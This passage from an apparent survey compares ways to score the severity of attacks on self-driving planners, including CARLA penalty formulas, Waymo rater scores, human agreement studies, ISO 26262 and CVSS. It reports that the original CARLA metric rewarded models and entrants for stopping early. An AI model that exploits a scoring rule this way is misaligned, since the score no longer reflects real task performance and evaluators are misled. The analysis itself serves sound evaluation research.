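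Under strict priority, a tiny violation can decide which path is worse. If the pedestrian rule always comes first, a path that passes 1 cm too close to someone is worse than one that crosses the lane line for a whole kilometre, and a 1 cm measurement error could reverse the result. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts rules into groups of equal priority. If the most important rules that two trajectories break are in the same group, the trajectory with the smaller maximum violation is better. This avoids false precision within a group, but a tiny violation in a higher-priority group still outweighs any violation in a lower one.

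A rulebook also misses any harm that its rules don't cover. Under the two rules in the example, the 3 m shift would be acceptable even if a lorry were coming the other way.

### Multiplying penalties together

The CARLA driving score, used in several of the closed-loop tests above, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, P. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, P starts at 1, and each offence multiplies it by a fixed number:

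| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.6 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.7 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.8 |

Suppose one attack makes the car hit a pedestrian, but the car still completes the route and scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. Another attack freezes the car harmlessly after 45% of the route, so the car scores 45. By this measure, freezing the car is the more severe attack because it produces the lower score. Running two red lights without hitting anyone also counts as worse than hitting the pedestrian, because the score is 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49.

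The first result depends on a small difference. If the penalty for hitting a pedestrian were 0.44 instead of 0.5, the collision would score 44 and the order would change. Other benchmarks use harsher penalties. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), hitting a pedestrian sets the term for that event to zero. The benchmark multiplies its terms, so the whole score is presumably zero, well below that of a frozen car.

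Multiplication has a stranger effect on long routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) showed that a car can improve its score by giving up. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, s the distance driven, and I the average penalty factor per kilometre. If offences occur at a steady rate, the expected score is about

100 · (s ÷ L) · I^s

The first part grows steadily with distance, but the second shrinks exponentially, so their product is largest at s = −1 ÷ ln I. For a driving model called TF++, I was 0.43, so the best place to stop was after 1.18 km of a route of about 10 km. In one set of tests, TF++ scored 0.96 when it drove on and 5.10 when the researchers made it stop early. An attack that disabled the car after about a kilometre would therefore have raised its score about fivefold.

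Competitors had noticed this too. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* now defines

P = 1 ÷ (1 + Σⱼ cⱼ · nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of offences of type j. The coefficient cⱼ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. With offences at a steady rate, driving further now raises the expected score. Two red lights now score 56, which is better than hitting a pedestrian. But the car that hits a pedestrian and completes the route still scores 50, and the frozen car still scores 45. Four missed stop signs also score 50, exactly as bad as one pedestrian.

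Counting only perfect runs avoids these exchange rates but discards severity. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the success rate in Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, doesn't depend on how serious a failure was.

### Asking people to rate trajectories

People can judge a path without a formula for what makes it good. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 unusual driving scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, some of which have ratings. A prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories for the car at a critical moment, and the researchers reduce these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. A trained rater picks three, including at least one good one, and scores each out of 10. The rater deducts 2 points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more for several faults at once.

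The "rater feedback score" of a new trajectory depends on how close it comes to these three. Each rated trajectory has a box around its position after 3 seconds and another after 5 seconds. For a fast car, the boxes allow these errors, and for the slowest cars half as much:

| Time | Sideways | Lengthwise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

A trajectory inside the box gets the full rating. Outside it, the score is

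rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the error divided by the limit, in whichever direction that ratio is larger. The program takes the best of the three scores at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

The two paths in the example from the start of this section are again ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the car is moving fast and the raters gave the clean path a 10. A path 0.5 m closer to the pedestrian is inside both boxes, so it also scores 10. A path 3 m to the side has e = 3 after 3 seconds and e = 1.67 after 5 seconds. The scores at those times are 0.1 and 2.2, which average about 1.1, so the path gets the minimum score of 4. It would score higher only if a rater had also approved a lane change.

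The score therefore drops abruptly, from 10 to the minimum by the time a path exceeds both limits by 40%. Beyond that, an odd but safe manoeuvre scores the same as driving into a crowd.

Xu and colleagues compared the rater feedback score with average displacement error (ADE) for 19 driving models and found that the two were only mildly related. WayNet had one of the smallest errors but a lower rating than most models, while HMVLM had a larger error than many and one of the best ratings. The comparison shows that the measures differ, but it doesn't show which is the better guide to safety.

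### How far do people agree?

Xu and colleagues give no figure for agreement between raters, and there is reason to expect disagreement. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the US found that people's scores for simulated drives varied widely. The laboratory suggests that people can spot bad driving but aren't trained to rank its different forms, such as judging whether weaving is worse than speeding.

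A yes-or-no question may be easier. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, showed people a planned path and the path of an expert driver in 151 of the Waymo scenes. They asked whether the planned path added any threat that the expert's path didn't have. Three of the project's own researchers gave the same answer 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. (Kappa corrects for lucky agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.)

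That figure is probably close to the best people can do, because it excludes answers of "not sure" and the researchers had left out scenes where the future was obviously uncertain. Two of the three people also gave less consistent answers until they received more examples. Two people from outside the project, who had no such training, agreed less.

These were the results for three planners:

| Planner | ADE over 5 seconds | Paths that added any threat | Paths that added a collision threat |
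|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine had the smallest error and the most threats. But the errors differ by only 0.18 m, so this is better evidence that small differences in error are a poor guide to safety than that larger errors are safer. The 65% is also less alarming than it sounds, because the 32 kinds of threat include low-quality driving as well as collisions. A single yes-or-no answer doesn't show how severe a threat is, and only the separate categories give some indication of it.

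High human ratings didn't rule out threats, as 40% of the paths with the highest rater feedback scores still added one. VMA's official average rating was 8.06, close to the best published result of 8.135 in October 2026, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). Two groups of people reached opposite conclusions about one scene, in which the expert driver gave way to a cyclist and the planner didn't. The planner still scored 10 because Waymo's raters had given full marks to a path that didn't give way either.

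Sun and colleagues argue that their question is more reliable than rater feedback scores because it finds the same difficult scenes for different planners, but their comparison doesn't favour the question once chance overlap is taken into account. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP did. When they picked each planner's worst 10% of scenes by rater feedback score, the overlap was only 25%. But the question flagged about half of all scenes, and larger sets overlap more by chance. When they picked the worst 50% by score, the overlap was 70%. With either the question or the 50% cutoff, the planners shared about 1.4 times as many scenes as chance would produce.

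For testing attacks, the expert's path also has the usual weakness of a recording, that the attack may have made it out of date.

### Severity classes in engineering and security

Safety engineers were separating harm from chance long before anyone attacked a neural network. Those who follow ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in the electronic systems of road vehicles, rate each hazard in three ways:

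- **Severity** runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that are likely to be fatal.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and describes how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm.

The three ratings together give a level from A to D, which determines how strictly engineers must develop and test the system. A hazard with the highest value for all three ratings gets level D. Lowering any one rating by a step lowers the level to C.

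The standard's separation of harm from chance is useful for judging attacks, but its method of estimating chance doesn't suit them. Exposure ratings assume that faults occur at random times, whereas an attacker can wait until a pedestrian is in front of the car. The severity classes are also too coarse to compare similar attacks, since every attack that could steer a fast car into a person is rated S3. Engineers use the classes to decide how carefully to build a braking system, before they know how it will fail. ISO/SAE 21434, a companion standard for deliberate attacks on vehicles, is closer to what evaluators need. It rates damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy separately, and assesses the ease of the attack apart from the damage.

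The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software security flaws from 0 to 10 so that organisations can decide what to repair first. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage this would do to the secrecy, correctness and availability of data and systems. The base score has no separate measure of physical injury, although version 4.0 lets analysts record it separately.

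This can produce odd results for robots. Suppose one flaw lets anyone on the internet read a robot's files, and another lets someone who plugs in a device falsify the robot's path. Under the formula in version 3.1, the first scores 7.5 and the second 4.6. The first flaw scores higher because it is easier to exploit, even if the false path could kill someone. That order may be right for a team repairing thousands of flaws, but it doesn't rank them by the harm they could cause.

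The security organisation OWASP has been extending CVSS to AI agents. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System adds ratings for features that could make a flaw more dangerous, such as the agent's autonomy, memory and access to tools. These ratings describe what an agent could do with a given flaw, not what it did in a particular attacked run, so an evaluator can't use them to judge that forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger was worse than an unnecessary check of the bank balance.

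### One number or a profile?

A single number for severity is useful. A program that searches for the worst attack needs one quantity to maximise, and a company choosing between two planners has to weigh crashes against delays somehow. Researchers who report ten measures can also emphasise whichever one makes their attack look strongest.

The trouble is that a single number hides the weights that produced it. Sahu and colleagues published enough detail to show what difference this makes. These are three of their attacks on the driving model Transfuser, all on the same route and all affecting every camera image:

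| Measure | Interference | Ghost objects | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.26 | 5.44 | 0.13 |
| Route completed | 0.26% | 100% | 65% |
| Collisions | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Red lights run | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average distance from lane centre | 1.04 m | 0.26 m | 1.47 m |

Which attack looks worse depends on the metric. Electromagnetic interference was about twenty times as damaging as ghost objects by driving score, and it also looks worse by route completion and distance from the lane centre. But the car under interference moved only about 3 m and hit nothing, while the car that detected ghost objects had five collisions and ran a red light. CARLA's newer formula would widen the gap in driving score, because the car with five collisions would score about 20 and the car under interference would still score 0.26.

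Some attacks can be ranked without deciding how much weight each measure deserves. The blur was worse than the ghost objects on all five measures, so any sensible way of combining the scores would also rank it as worse. Reporting the measures separately shows which rankings hold regardless of the weights and which depend on someone's priorities.

The measures in the profile should each provide a different kind of evidence. Guan and colleagues recommend at least one measure from real recordings and one from a closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. They add that good results on different driving benchmarks support different claims. A useful profile of an attack would give the clean and attacked values of the margin for each safety rule, the share of goals reached, the regret on journeys that reached their goals, and the collisions by type and speed. Where engineers can calculate the distance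 to critical states, the profile should include it too, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried.

Evaluators who need a single number can set its weights before they run the attacks, then report how far those weights would have to change to alter the ranking. For the ghost objects to look worse than the interference under CARLA's original formula, the penalty multiplier for hitting another vehicle would have to fall from 0.6 to below 0.33. Operators may find that value far too harsh for an empty test track or far too lenient for a school bus.
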